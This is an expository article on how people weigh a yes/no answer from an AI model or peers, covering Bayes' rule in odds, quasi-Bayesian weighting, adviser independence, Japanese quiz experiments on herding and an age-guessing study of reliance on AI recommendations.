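# How people weigh an AI's yes/no answer: Bayesian updating, independence and overreliance

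## What one yes/no answer is worth as evidence

A yes/no answer from an AI model is evidence, like a friend's opinion or a medical test result. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how much such evidence should change a person's belief. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have measured how far people depart from that rule. Suppose a person is 55% sure that the answer to a question is "yes", and a model answers "no". How sure of "yes" should they be now, and how sure will they actually be?

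That case raises three questions. The first is what form of rule people use. For example, each further answer might shift belief by the same step, so that only the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers matters. Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia (2015), in *Bayesian decision making in human collectives with binary choices*, found roughly this pattern in people who saw their peers' quiz answers. The second question is how much weight a single answer gets, meaning the size of the step. The third is about independence, or whether the person treats the answer as new information or allows for the chance that it repeats what they already had. These questions are separate, because someone can update in exactly the Bayesian form but take steps half the right size, or give each answer the right weight but still go badly wrong by counting one source twice.

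### Bayes' rule in odds

The calculation is shortest in odds. A probability of 55% is odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. Bayes' rule is then:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

An answer's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the model is to give that answer when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". It then outputs "no" 80% of the time when "no" is correct and 20% of the time when "yes" is correct, so its "no" has a likelihood ratio of 4. That answer divides the odds of "yes" by 4, from 1.22 (a probability of 55%) to about 0.31 (23%).

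Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing worked this way as a wartime codebreaker, in a paper that Britain declassified only decades later. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, called the likelihood ratio the "factor" and measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. His example was whether a certain man died of heart failure. The starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is about 12 decibans in favour, or 16 to 1. (Turing admitted that his medical facts were probably hopeless.)

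On the log-odds scale, the person who is 55% sure starts 0.9 decibans in favor of "yes". The table shows their belief in "yes" after a single "no" from a model, for models of different accuracy, along with the same figure for people who start out more confident.

| Model is right | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Starting from 55% | Starting from 70% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1.5 | 1.8 | 45% | 61% | 86% |
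| 80% of the time | 4 | 6.0 | 23% | 37% | 69% |
| 95% of the time | 19 | 12.8 | 6% | 11% | 32% |

If a model errs equally often in both directions, a person should adopt its answer whenever their confidence is below its accuracy. Someone who is 55% sure should therefore switch even when the model that disagrees is right only 60% of the time. Following this rule can mean deferring often. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, is 70% sure each time, and is well calibrated, so 70 of the answers are right. They then consult a model that is right on 80 of the questions and whose errors are independent of theirs. The two disagree 38 times, and the model is right in 24 of those cases and the person in 14. With nothing else to go on, the person will get the most answers right by accepting the model's answer all 38 times, even though 14 of those switches replace a right answer with a wrong one.

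### Independence given the truth

As Turing spelled out, his addition works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both if the man died of heart failure and if he did not. This independence given the truth requires advisers' errors to be unrelated, but the advisers can still agree more often than chance. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of questions, because both are usually right.

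Suppose two such advisers both answer "yes" to someone who starts from even odds. If they are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 = 16 and belief should rise to 94%. If the second copied the first, the ratio stays at 4 and belief should rise only to 80%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the general rule in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). The second opinion contributes its own likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the second adviser agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability of agreement when the first is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the agreement adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the first adviser only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong.

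The second adviser may also copy the first only partly. Suppose the second adviser agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. This adviser is still right on 80% of questions, but their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, so belief in the shared answer should reach 86%. The copier, the partial copier and the independent adviser are all equally accurate, so readers cannot distinguish them by a published accuracy figure.

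*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who copies a source only after checking its reliability does supply some evidence, namely that the source passed the check. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett accepts Lackey's point but keeps the principle by defining dependence in terms of prediction. If one could have been certain in advance that two people would agree, their shared opinion counts as one. In Barnett's example, one person sexes chickens by their head movements and millions of others by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody misapplies them. When the lone judge and the millions disagree about a chicken, an onlooker should give each answer about a 50% chance. Lackey's case also fits this definition, because nobody could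 be certain beforehand that the source would pass the check.

The same condition applies to the model's answer and the person's own starting belief. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process"), participants judge from a photograph whether someone is over 21, then see an AI recommendation based on the same photograph. The AI's hit rates are enough to compute the right final belief only if, among people in the same true age group, its errors are unrelated to what the participant saw in the photograph. Otherwise, the participant needs the AI's hit rates for photographs they would see as similar to this one, which nobody supplies.

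### A rule with adjustable weights

People seldom match Bayes' rule exactly, so researchers need a way to describe the miss. The usual one goes back to the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, tested whether people ignore prior information, and the rule that came out of that work puts one exponent on the evidence and another on the prior:

odds after = (likelihood ratio)^c × (odds before)^d

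Bayes' rule is the case of the quasi-Bayesian rule where both exponents, c and d, equal 1. If c is below 1, the person updates as though the answer were less reliable than it is, and if c is above 1, as though it were more reliable. If d is below 1, the person underweights their prior, an error known as base-rate neglect, and if d is above 1, they overweight it.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) pooled experiments in which people see chips drawn from one of two urns of known composition and estimate which urn it is. After a single draw, the average c was 0.70, or 0.86 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. Across samples of all sizes, d was about 0.60. People therefore tended to underweight both the evidence and the prior. With c at 0.70 and d at 1, the person who started at 55% and got a "no" from the 80% model would end at 32% instead of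 23%.

Benjamin stresses that the size of each exponent matters, not only which is larger. For example, someone with c at 0.70 and d at 0.60 is 90% sure of "yes" and gets a "no" from the 80% model. Bayes' rule would leave them at 69%, but they drop to 59%. They move too far even though they discount the answer, because they also discount their prior.

The exponent also doesn't show why a person gave the answer that much weight. A c of 0.5 applied to an 80% adviser gives a factor of 2, the same as full weight on an adviser who is right 67% of the time. The person may be wrong about the model's accuracy, or may know it but be reluctant to act on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these two problems call for different remedies. Telling people the model's accuracy might fix the first but would do little for the second.

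### When a choice flips

Many experiments record only which answer a person finally chooses. Under the quasi-Bayesian rule, a person who disagrees with the model switches to its answer when c times the log of the likelihood ratio exceeds d times the person's log-odds for their own answer. This point is called the switching threshold. If d is 1 and the model is 80% accurate, a person who is 55% confident in their own answer switches when c exceeds about 0.15. A person who is 70% confident switches when c exceeds about 0.61, and a person who is more than 80% confident switches only if they overweight the model's answer.

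So a person near 50% adopts the answer while giving it hardly any weight. With c at 0.2, someone who starts at 55% ends at 48%, a seven-point move that changes their choice. Someone who starts at 90% and gives the answer its full weight falls 21 points, to 69%, and keeps their original choice. If we looked only at their choices, we would conclude that only the first person took the advice. The same problem arises with groups. Even if everybody has a c of 0.5, a group that starts at 55% will always switch, while a group that starts at 70% never will.

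This matters when reading the literature because switching is a common measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Eight reported how often people's decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed an initial decision after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether following the AI was warranted. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an alternative called weight of advice, which measures how far people shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. For a yes/no question, this means asking people for a probability before and after they see the AI's answer.

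If an experimenter varies the priors and the strength of the evidence, the point at which people switch their choice gives the ratio of c to d, but not their sizes. Doubling both exponents would change every stated probability but no error-free choice. Grether's participants only guessed which of two states was true, so Benjamin cautions that the absolute size of the weights in that experiment is hard to interpret.

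### Overreliance and underreliance

The most common definitions of overreliance and underreliance are based on outcomes. A person over-relies when they end up with the AI's wrong answer and under-relies when they reject its right one. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person over-relies even if they had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. A newer view, which they trace to Schemmer and colleagues, includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

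Guo and colleagues argue that outcome-based definitions lead to contradictions. The 100 questions above provide an example. Suppose the person switches to the model's answer on a random half of the 38 disagreements. They get 75 right, better than their own 70 but worse than the model's 80, so they should have followed it more. But by the traditional count, there are 13 cases of overreliance (seven right answers abandoned and six mistakes shared with the model) and 12 of underreliance. A researcher going by that count would try to make people more sceptical of the model, which would make them less accurate.

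Reliance is better judged by what the evidence available to the person supported. Overreliance is following the model's answer when that evidence, properly weighed, favoured the other answer. Underreliance is keeping one's own answer when the evidence favoured the model's. Following an accurate adviser on a question it gets wrong is neither. Guo and colleagues measure reliance by comparing how often people take the AI's side in disagreements with how often an ideal Bayesian would, given the same information.

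The value of an answer as evidence depends on the model's accuracy on the question at hand, which can differ a good deal from its average accuracy. The age-guessing AI that Kovach and colleagues used was right about 76% of the time, but it recognised 82.5% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under. Its "over 21" answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and its "under 21" answer a ratio of 4. A person who starts from even odds should be 73% confident in an "over 21" answer and 80% confident in an "under 21" answer, so the 76% average is slightly too high for the first and slightly too low for the second.

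Differences between questions can matter much more. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on two thirds of questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 80%. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds, and who can tell them apart, should follow the model on the first kind and ignore it on the second. They would get 87 of 100 questions right and side with the model in 56% of disagreements. An equally accurate person who sides with the model in a random 56% of disagreements would get 76 right. Both follow the model at the ideal rate, but the second person over-relies on it for some questions and under-relies on it for others. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, to distinguish it from the loss from following the model too often or too rarely overall.

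In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, the AI was right on 75% of trials. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected. The way the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise accuracy.

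## Quiz experiments with answers from peers

The evidence that people go by the difference between the two counts comes from quizzes that the physicist Shintaro Mori and two co-authors ran at Japanese universities to study herding. Eguíluz and colleagues later reanalysed the data. Participants answered each two-option question alone, then again after seeing one earlier participant's answer, and again as they saw more earlier answers. The data therefore show how the same people respond to one peer, to five and to twenty-one.

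### The two quizzes

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) describe the quizzes in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*. In October 2010, two groups of 31 students at Kitasato University each answered 100 questions face to face with an experimenter. In the summer of 2011, two groups of 52 students at Hokkaido University answered 120 questions on a website. One question was whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived in the Jurassic or the Cretaceous, and another was whether Tchaikovsky or Beethoven was famous for the "Pathétique" symphony. The organisers wanted questions that most people would have to guess, so for the face-to-face quiz they chose ones that only one of the five experimenters could answer. The ten best students in the face-to-face quiz earned a small bonus of 1,000 yen (about $12), and each correct answer in the web quiz earned only one yen.

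The students in a group took turns answering each question. Each student first answered alone, then answered again each time they were shown more of the earlier answers. The face-to-face quiz showed the previous student's answer, then the counts for the previous two, three, five, seven and nine students, and finally the counts for everyone so far. The web quiz went from one to five, eleven, twenty-one and then everyone. The screen showed only the totals. In one example the majority was wrong, with 22 students having chosen Beethoven and 9 Tchaikovsky.

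Mori and colleagues sort the questions by how many students got them right without help. By those counts, students working alone were right about 60% of the time in the face-to-face quiz and 58% in the web quiz. After seeing five earlier answers, students in the web quiz were right about 62% of the time, so the peers' answers helped somewhat.

### From Bayes' rule to the difference rule

The formula that Eguíluz and colleagues fitted follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps. Call the right answer A and the wrong one B. A student who starts with probability P₀ that A is right has odds against A of

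p = (1 − P₀) / P₀

Suppose the student takes every peer to be right with the same probability q, whichever answer is correct. When a peer chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds against A by

s = (1 − q) / q

When a peer chooses B, it divides those odds by s. If the peers' errors are independent, the student can apply these steps one after another. After nA answers for A and nB answers for B, the odds against A are p × s^nA ÷ s^nB, or p s^(nA−nB). A probability equals 1 divided by 1 plus the odds against, so

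P(A) = 1 / (1 + p s^(nA−nB))

Only the difference between the counts matters, because each B cancels one A. Three As and two Bs have the same effect as a single A.

The number p describes the student's initial belief. A value of 1 means even odds, and a smaller value means the student already leans towards the right answer. The number s describes the weight the student gives one peer's answer, with 1/s as the likelihood ratio. If s is 0.5, each answer doubles or halves the odds, and if s is 1, the student ignores peers.

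Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, had already derived this formula for sticklebacks choosing between two hiding places. They acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption. They also had to assume how a fish acts on its beliefs, since an observer sees only where it goes. They chose probability matching, meaning that a fish that gives one place a 62% chance of being the better one goes there 62% of the time. Eguíluz and colleagues make the same assumption about students.

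### The fitted weights

Eguíluz and colleagues pooled all students and questions, calculated the share of correct answers for each pair of counts, and fitted p and s to those shares. The table shows the chance of a correct response that each fit implies. A value of +1 means the peers gave one more right answer than wrong ones.

| Right minus wrong answers seen | Face-to-face quiz (p = 0.81, s = 0.75) | Web quiz (p = 0.82, s = 0.87) |
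|---|---|---|
| −5 | 23% | 38% |
| −1 | 48% | 51% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| +1 | 62% | 58% |
| +5 | 84% | 71% |

One peer's answer therefore has a small likelihood ratio, about 1.33 in the face-to-face quiz and 1.15 in the web quiz. Eguíluz and colleagues cite values of s from two fish experiments that correspond to larger ratios, about 2.5 and 1.6.

The formula typically differed from the data by 4.2 percentage points in the face-to-face quiz and 5.9 in the web quiz. It also roughly fit individual questions when each had its own p and s. Across questions, p and s seemed unrelated, so students gave peers about as much weight on hard questions as on easy ones. An ideal Bayesian who could tell which questions were hard would have trusted peers less on those.

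### Difference or proportion

The rival hypothesis was the proportion rule, under which only the share of peers choosing an answer matters, so two out of three should have the same effect as six out of nine. Under the difference rule, six out of nine should have a larger effect because the margin is three instead of one. With the face-to-face values, the difference rule gives a 62% chance of a correct response after two right answers out of three and a 75% chance after six out of nine.

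To test the proportion rule, Eguíluz and colleagues plotted the chance of a correct response against the share of peers who were right, separately for each number of peers shown, and fitted a straight line to each plot. If the rule held, all the lines would have the same slope. Instead, the slope increased with the number of peers, so the same share influenced people more when it came from more peers. Mori and colleagues had already found this pattern in the web quiz among the students they classed as not knowing the answer.

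The slope seemed to level off at the largest numbers, and Eguíluz and colleagues suggest that the proportion rule might hold once the group is big enough. However, the slope would also level off somewhat under the difference rule. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line fitted to it cannot keep getting steeper.

The data rule out the pure proportion rule over the range tested, but they don't single out the difference rule. Eguíluz and colleagues compared six formulas. Theirs came second in the face-to-face quiz and fifth in the web quiz. The best in both was one that other researchers had proposed for the group movements of capuchin monkeys, with an error of 0.035 against 0.042 in the face-to-face quiz and 0.046 against 0.059 in the web quiz:

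P(A) = (δ + ε nA) / (1 + ε (nA + nB))

This is a weighted average of a starting tendency, δ, and the share of peers who chose A. The weight on the share grows with the number of peers. When ε is 0.41, the face-to-face value, that weight is 29% for one answer and 79% for nine. The formula and the difference rule each have two adjustable numbers, so greater flexibility doesn't explain why the formula fit better. Eguíluz and colleagues prefer their own rule because it is simple and follows from an account of how people reason, whereas the monkey formula was proposed only as a curve that fits the data.

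The two formulas give different results for large groups. If 60 peers choose the right answer and 40 the wrong one, the difference rule fitted to the web data gives a 95% chance of a correct response, compared with 60% under the averaging formula. Eguíluz and colleagues say that data on larger numbers of answers would help decide between the models.

A single answer can't distinguish the difference rule from the proportion rule. The difference can only be +1 or −1 and the share can only be 100% or 0%, so any pair of responses is compatible with both. But the choice of formula still affects the estimated weight. In the averaging formula, one right answer in the face-to-face quiz raises the chance of a correct response from 63% to 74%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 45%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.7 and 2.1, well above the 1.33 that the difference rule gives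 for the same quiz.

### Choices, copied answers and repeated questions

Students in these quizzes chose answers without stating probabilities, so the fitted weight describes the group's choices. It equals the weight each student gives a peer's answer only if students match probabilities, choosing each option as often as they think it is right. A student who wants to get the most answers right should instead always pick the option that seems more likely. If students did this, the share choosing A would still rise gradually with the number of peers in favour, because students who start out surer need more peers to change their minds. If the students' starting log-odds follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread σ, the share choosing A follows exactly the formula above, but the likelihood ratio each student gives a peer's answer is (1/s)^σ instead of 1/s. The same data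 are therefore compatible with quite different weights. With s at 0.75, the likelihood ratio is 1.33 if σ is 1 and 1.78 if σ is 2. A spread of 2 means that about half the students are more than 90% sure of one answer or the other before they see any peers' answers.

An average can also obscure differences between people. For each question, Mori and colleagues divide the students into those who know the answer and ignore everybody else, and those who guess and may copy others. Eguíluz and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not include this difference.

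Another assumption, that peers' answers are independent, was false here. According to Mori and colleagues, even when a student saw only one answer, the peer had usually given it after seeing someone else's, though Eguíluz and colleagues describe it as the peer's unaided answer. The larger counts were of answers from people who had seen similar counts themselves. Students could have guessed this, since they were going through the same procedure, but the fitted weight doesn't show whether they allowed for it.

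The peers' errors would have been related even without copying, because some questions mislead most people. The web quiz produced 240 sets of unaided answers (120 questions for each of two groups), and in 60 of them at most 45% of students were right. If errors were independent, five unaided students who all gave the same answer would give a likelihood ratio of about 5. Given the spread of difficulty that Mori and colleagues report, the ratio is only a little over 3. Under Bayes' rule, each peer should therefore get less weight when there are more peers, which may partly explain why the weight was lower in the web quiz, where students saw more answers at a time.

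The gradual procedure may have further lowered the weight students gave their peers' answers. *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012) reports an experiment in which another 120 Hokkaido students went straight from answering alone to seeing the counts for everyone before them. They followed the majority more readily than the students in the web quiz, who by that point could have answered the same question five times. People who consult a model usually see its answer all at once, so the quiz weights may understate how much that answer would sway them.

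### Other experiments on following peers

Economists have studied a similar choice in games where each player gets a private hint, such as a ball drawn from one of two urns, sees what earlier players chose, and then bets. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. When the best bet was to follow the others against their own hint, players chose wrongly more than half the time. They earned 53% of what they could have in these situations, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random. To maximise earnings, a player should abandon the hint once it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1.

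Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker estimated how reliable the hints were from the data, although the experimenters had told players the true figures. They argued that this could make sensible play look like error. Their objection concerns the size of the effect more than its direction. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, a review of how people use majority opinion, cite later work by the same critics as part of the evidence that players give their private hints too much weight.

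Mercier and Morin's review finds this tendency well beyond betting games. People often give their own opinion more weight than another person's even when they have no reason to think themselves more competent. Many experiments find that people follow a majority more readily when it is larger, both as a share and in absolute numbers, but others find no effect of absolute numbers. Researchers also disagree about whether people follow majorities more or less than in proportion to their size, and Mercier and Morin see no decisive evidence for either view over a linear relationship.

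*Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups* (Park, Goïame and colleagues, 2017) is a cleaner test of whether the number of peers matters, because it separates group size from the peers' average opinion. Participants sentenced murderers in 52 fictional cases, then saw the average sentence chosen by either 5 or 20 other jurors. For the same gap between their own sentence and the average, participants changed their sentence more when the group was large and less when they were confident in their own judgment. A Bayesian model predicted the changes better than two alternatives. Because participants answered in years rather than yes or no, the experiment supports the general idea that people weigh sources by credibility, but not the yes/no formula in particular.

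Mercier and Morin report that people tend to ignore statistical signs that opinions depend on one another. In one experiment, participants did so even though the researchers had told them that forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8. People do better with concrete signs, such as learning that several informants heard the story from the same person, but they don't always adjust for these either. Readers of several newspaper articles gave the claim no more weight when the articles cited different experts than when they all relied on one.

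The weight people give a peer also depends on the task. Pérez, Zamora and Eguíluz (2016), in *Collective intelligence*, ran an online game in which players had to reconstruct a sequence of ten colours. Each player had seen only three of the ten positions but could watch the guesses of four neighbours, who might have seen others. The same kind of Bayesian formula fitted best with s between 0.5 and 0.57, a likelihood ratio of 1.75 to 2 for each neighbour. This is well above the quiz weights, perhaps because players realised that a neighbour might know the colour for certain. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

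### What the quizzes predict for a model's answer

Eguíluz and colleagues didn't study AI, so any prediction about a model is an extrapolation from their numbers and depends on why students gave their peers so little weight. The students may have been right to. A peer who is right 55% of the time, the starting accuracy in the fitted formula, provides a likelihood ratio of 1.22, and one who is right 58% to 60% of the time provides 1.4 to 1.5, so either justifies only a small update. The fitted weights of 1.15 and 1.33 are close to that range. The face-to-face students gave peers slightly too much weight if peers were right 55% of the time, and too little if peers were right 60% of the time, which was the students' own accuracy when answering alone.

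If people weight a source by how accurate they think it is, they should respond much more strongly to a good model than to a peer. A model that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9, which equals the combined weight of about 8 peers at the face-to-face weight (1.33 to the power of 7.6 is about 9) or 16 at the web weight. With the higher weights in the averaging formula, it would equal three to five peers. If people instead adjust by a habitual amount when they hear someone else's answer, and do the same with the model's, they will hardly change their beliefs.

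The table shows both possibilities for someone who leans towards "yes" and gets a "no" from the 90% model. It also includes a case that uses the average exponent of 0.70 from Benjamin's urn experiments, and one that applies the averaging formula to beliefs, so the person moves 29% of the way towards the model's answer.

| Weight given to the model's "no" | Starting from 55% | Starting from 70% | Starting from 90% |
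|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight (likelihood ratio 9) | 12% | 21% | 50% |
| Benjamin's average exponent, 0.70 | 21% | 33% | 66% |
| Averaging formula, face-to-face quiz | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Difference rule, face-to-face quiz | 48% | 64% | 87% |
| Difference rule, web quiz | 52% | 67% | 89% |

With calibrated weighting, someone who starts out 70% sure of "yes" should end up fairly sure of "no" after the model says "no". If they gave the model either peer weight from the difference rule, they would still answer "yes". Weizsäcker's 2-to-1 threshold gives a result in between. When a model that is 90% accurate disagrees with someone who was 70% sure, the odds that the person is wrong are 3.9 to 1, so the average player would switch. With an 80% accurate model the odds are only 1.7 to 1, so the average player would keep the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

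The quizzes don't show which of these will happen, because the students saw only one kind of source. The best reason to expect calibrated weighting comes from Mercier and Morin, who find that people take informants' competence into account, though they base this on few experiments. In one, the researchers asked participants to pay attention to accuracy, and the participants then discounted informants who had been inaccurate.

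A single answer can still test the Bayesian form, even though it cannot separate the difference rule from the proportion rule. If people multiply their odds, a given answer from a given model should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they start. If they average, the people who were most confident in the opposite answer should drop the furthest. In the table, a person who averages falls 26 points from 90% and 16 points from 55%, while under the difference rule with the face-to-face weight, the falls are 3 and 7 points.

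## Beliefs reported before and after a yes/no AI recommendation

The quiz experiments recorded only choices, so they can't show whether people multiply their odds or average their belief with the AI's answer. In their age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues asked for beliefs before and after each recommendation, collecting 60,252 pairs of beliefs. When the AI disagreed with participants who were almost certain, they changed their beliefs much more than Bayes' rule prescribes, while participants who were unsure changed theirs much less. No single likelihood ratio for the AI's answer can produce both results.

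### The age-guessing experiment

The 377 participants, all US residents, each judged 160 photographs of faces. Half of the people pictured were over 21, though participants didn't know the split. For each face, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the person was over 21. A pop-up from an "AI Assistant" then read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could adjust their estimate. Participants didn't find out during the task whether they or the AI had been right.

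Participants earned $6 for finishing and had a chance of a further $6. At the end, a computer picked one round at random and one of the two beliefs from that round, and that belief determined the chance of winning the bonus. In the standard quadratic form of such a rule, the chance is

1 − (r − x)²

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the person was over 21 and 0 if not. Someone who reports 80% wins with a 96% chance if the person was over 21 and a 36% chance if not. The average chance is highest when r equals the participant's real belief, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't pay. The researchers told participants only that truthful reports gave them the best chance, because earlier research had found that people report less truthfully when they know the details of the rule.

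One group of 189 people learned nothing about the AI. The other 188 read that it was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most humans but worse than the very best, and that it used only the photograph. For this group, the pop-up also gave accuracy figures in every round. (The main text describes these as the AI's hit rates for people over and under 21. The screenshot in the appendix shows how often each recommendation was right, which is easier to use.)

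### Most reports did not move

Participants' beliefs fell on the correct side of 50% 61.8% of the time before the recommendation and 66.2% of the time after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Even after seeing its answers, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI and would have done better by copying it every time.

In 78.6% of rounds, the second report was identical to the first. Thirty-two people never moved the slider, and another 302 moved it in fewer than half of their rounds. The average change was 7.8 percentage points across all rounds and about 36 points in the 21.4% of rounds where the report changed. The averages below therefore include many zeros and a few large changes.

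People who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 changed their report by an average of 0.8 points after the AI answered "Over 21". Bayes' rule wouldn't require much change there either, since it raises a belief of 95% only to 98%. But participants also updated little when they were less confident and the AI agreed with them. Kovach and colleagues estimate that average updating was indistinguishable from zero after "Over 21" for people who put the chance that someone was over 21 above 62%, and after "Under 21" for those who put it below 31%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 65% and sees "Over 21" should rise to 84%.

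In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar pattern in another experiment. In it, 240 people repeatedly used an AI, saw whether it had been right, and reported how likely it was to be right in future. Their reports didn't change 67.3% of the time. Across all reports, people changed their estimates about half as much as a Bayesian benchmark would. Among the reports that changed, the figure was 95%, but Biswas and colleagues warn that this comes from selecting those reports and doesn't show that those people were Bayesian. They add that an unchanged report could reflect a fixed belief, rounding, fatigue or a change too small to bother reporting.

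The same caution applies to the 78.6%. However, Bayes' rule requires a change of 19 points at 65%, and rounding can hardly hide a change that large. The unchanged reports were also concentrated where the participant already agreed with the AI, whereas fatigue alone would have spread them more evenly.

### Too far at the extremes, too little in the middle

The table compares the average beliefs people reported with those that the AI's likelihood ratios imply (2.75 for "Over 21" and 4 for "Under 21"). In the middle rows, 45% and 55% stand for the 40–50% and 50–60% bands. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would have justified the reported change.

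| Belief in "over 21" before | Recommendation | Bayes' rule | Reported | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% | 18 |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% | 1.4 |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% | 1.4 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% | 12 |

When the AI answered "Over 21", participants whose initial belief was 2.5% raised it by 29 points, when they should have raised it by about 4. Those who started near 45% raised their belief by 8 points, when they should have raised it by 24. In the middle of the scale, participants gave an AI that was right three times in four about the same weight as students in the face-to-face quiz gave a single peer (a ratio of 1.33). At the extremes, they treated the AI's answer as stronger evidence than it was.

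Participants who started out nearly certain changed their beliefs a lot, but on average not enough to change their answers. A participant who goes from a 2.5% to a 32% chance that the person is 21 or older still thinks the person is under 21. These participants therefore overweighted the AI's answer but did not overrely on it.

When participants retreated from near-certainty, they went further than their own stated belief and the AI's accuracy justified. This may not have been harmful, because many of the extreme beliefs were unjustified. The median participant's first reports had an average squared error of 0.267, while reporting 50% for every face would have scored 0.25. More than half of the participants would therefore have had a better chance of the bonus, on their first reports, if they had reported 50% every time.

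### Telling people the AI's accuracy

The group that knew the AI's accuracy behaved almost exactly like the group that didn't. Both left 78.6% of reports unchanged, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. In both groups, people barely changed their reported beliefs when the AI agreed with them and changed them most when it contradicted a view they held confidently.

The information barely changed people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so this result does not show that those beliefs are irrelevant. In a survey after the last round, the informed group, which had seen a figure of 76%, estimated on average that the AI had been right 68% of the time. The uninformed group estimated 67%. The information did raise estimates of how often "Over 21" was right, from 65% to 71%. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that such information may matter more when people start with badly mistaken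 views of a system.

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and those more confident in their own first judgments gave it less. These are correlations across people, so they don't show that changing someone's view of the AI would change how much they use it.

The small moves in the middle could come from a mistaken view of the AI's accuracy or from a reluctance to act on it, and the survey also helps to separate these explanations. An AI that is right 67% of the time on both kinds of face has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who believes the AI is this accurate and starts at 45% should rise 17 points, to 62%, after "Over 21", but the actual rise was 8 points. If people's survey estimates match what they believed during the task, underestimating the AI accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

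### Three rules for using an opaque recommendation

Kovach and colleagues fitted three rules to the data. One was the quasi-Bayesian rule, which they extended with a constant that allows for a general lean towards "over 21". In odds, with their estimates, it is

odds after = (likelihood ratio)^0.51 × (odds before)^0.78 × 1.15

Participants thus appear to underweight both the AI's answer and their own prior. But the rule still multiplies odds, and even a large change in the odds makes only a small difference to a probability near 0% or 100%. It therefore predicts that participants who start near those extremes will change their beliefs the least, but in the data they change them the most.

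The other two rules start from the idea that the person has no likelihood ratio to work with. Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, argue that users of a complex algorithm know too little about how it generates recommendations to have one. They propose a contraction rule, in which the person translates the recommendation into a belief it could stand for and moves part of the way there:

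belief after = ε × belief before + (1 − ε) × ρ

Here ρ is the belief that the recommendation stands for and ε is the weight on the person's own prior. In the age-guessing data, "Over 21" stood for a probability of 85% and had a weight of 0.30, while "Under 21" stood for 14% and had a weight of 0.23. After an "Over 21" recommendation, someone who starts at 2.5% moves more than someone who starts at 45%, because 2.5% is further from 85%.

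The capuchin formula that best fitted the quiz data uses the same kind of averaging, with a weight of 0.29 for a single answer in the face-to-face quiz. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, since the quiz figure describes shares of choices and the other describes beliefs. But in both cases averaging fitted better than multiplying odds.

Ke and colleagues derive the contraction rule from two main assumptions. The first is that if two people see the same recommendation, whoever was more confident before it stays more confident after it. The second is, roughly, that people come to believe a recommendation if enough independent and equally good sources repeat it. Under the contraction rule, the order of recommendations can matter. With the weights above, someone at 50% who sees "Over 21" and then "Under 21" ends at 50%, but someone who sees them in the reverse order ends at 55%. Under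 Bayes' rule with independent answers, the order makes no difference. The experiment showed only one recommendation per face, so it could not test for an order effect.

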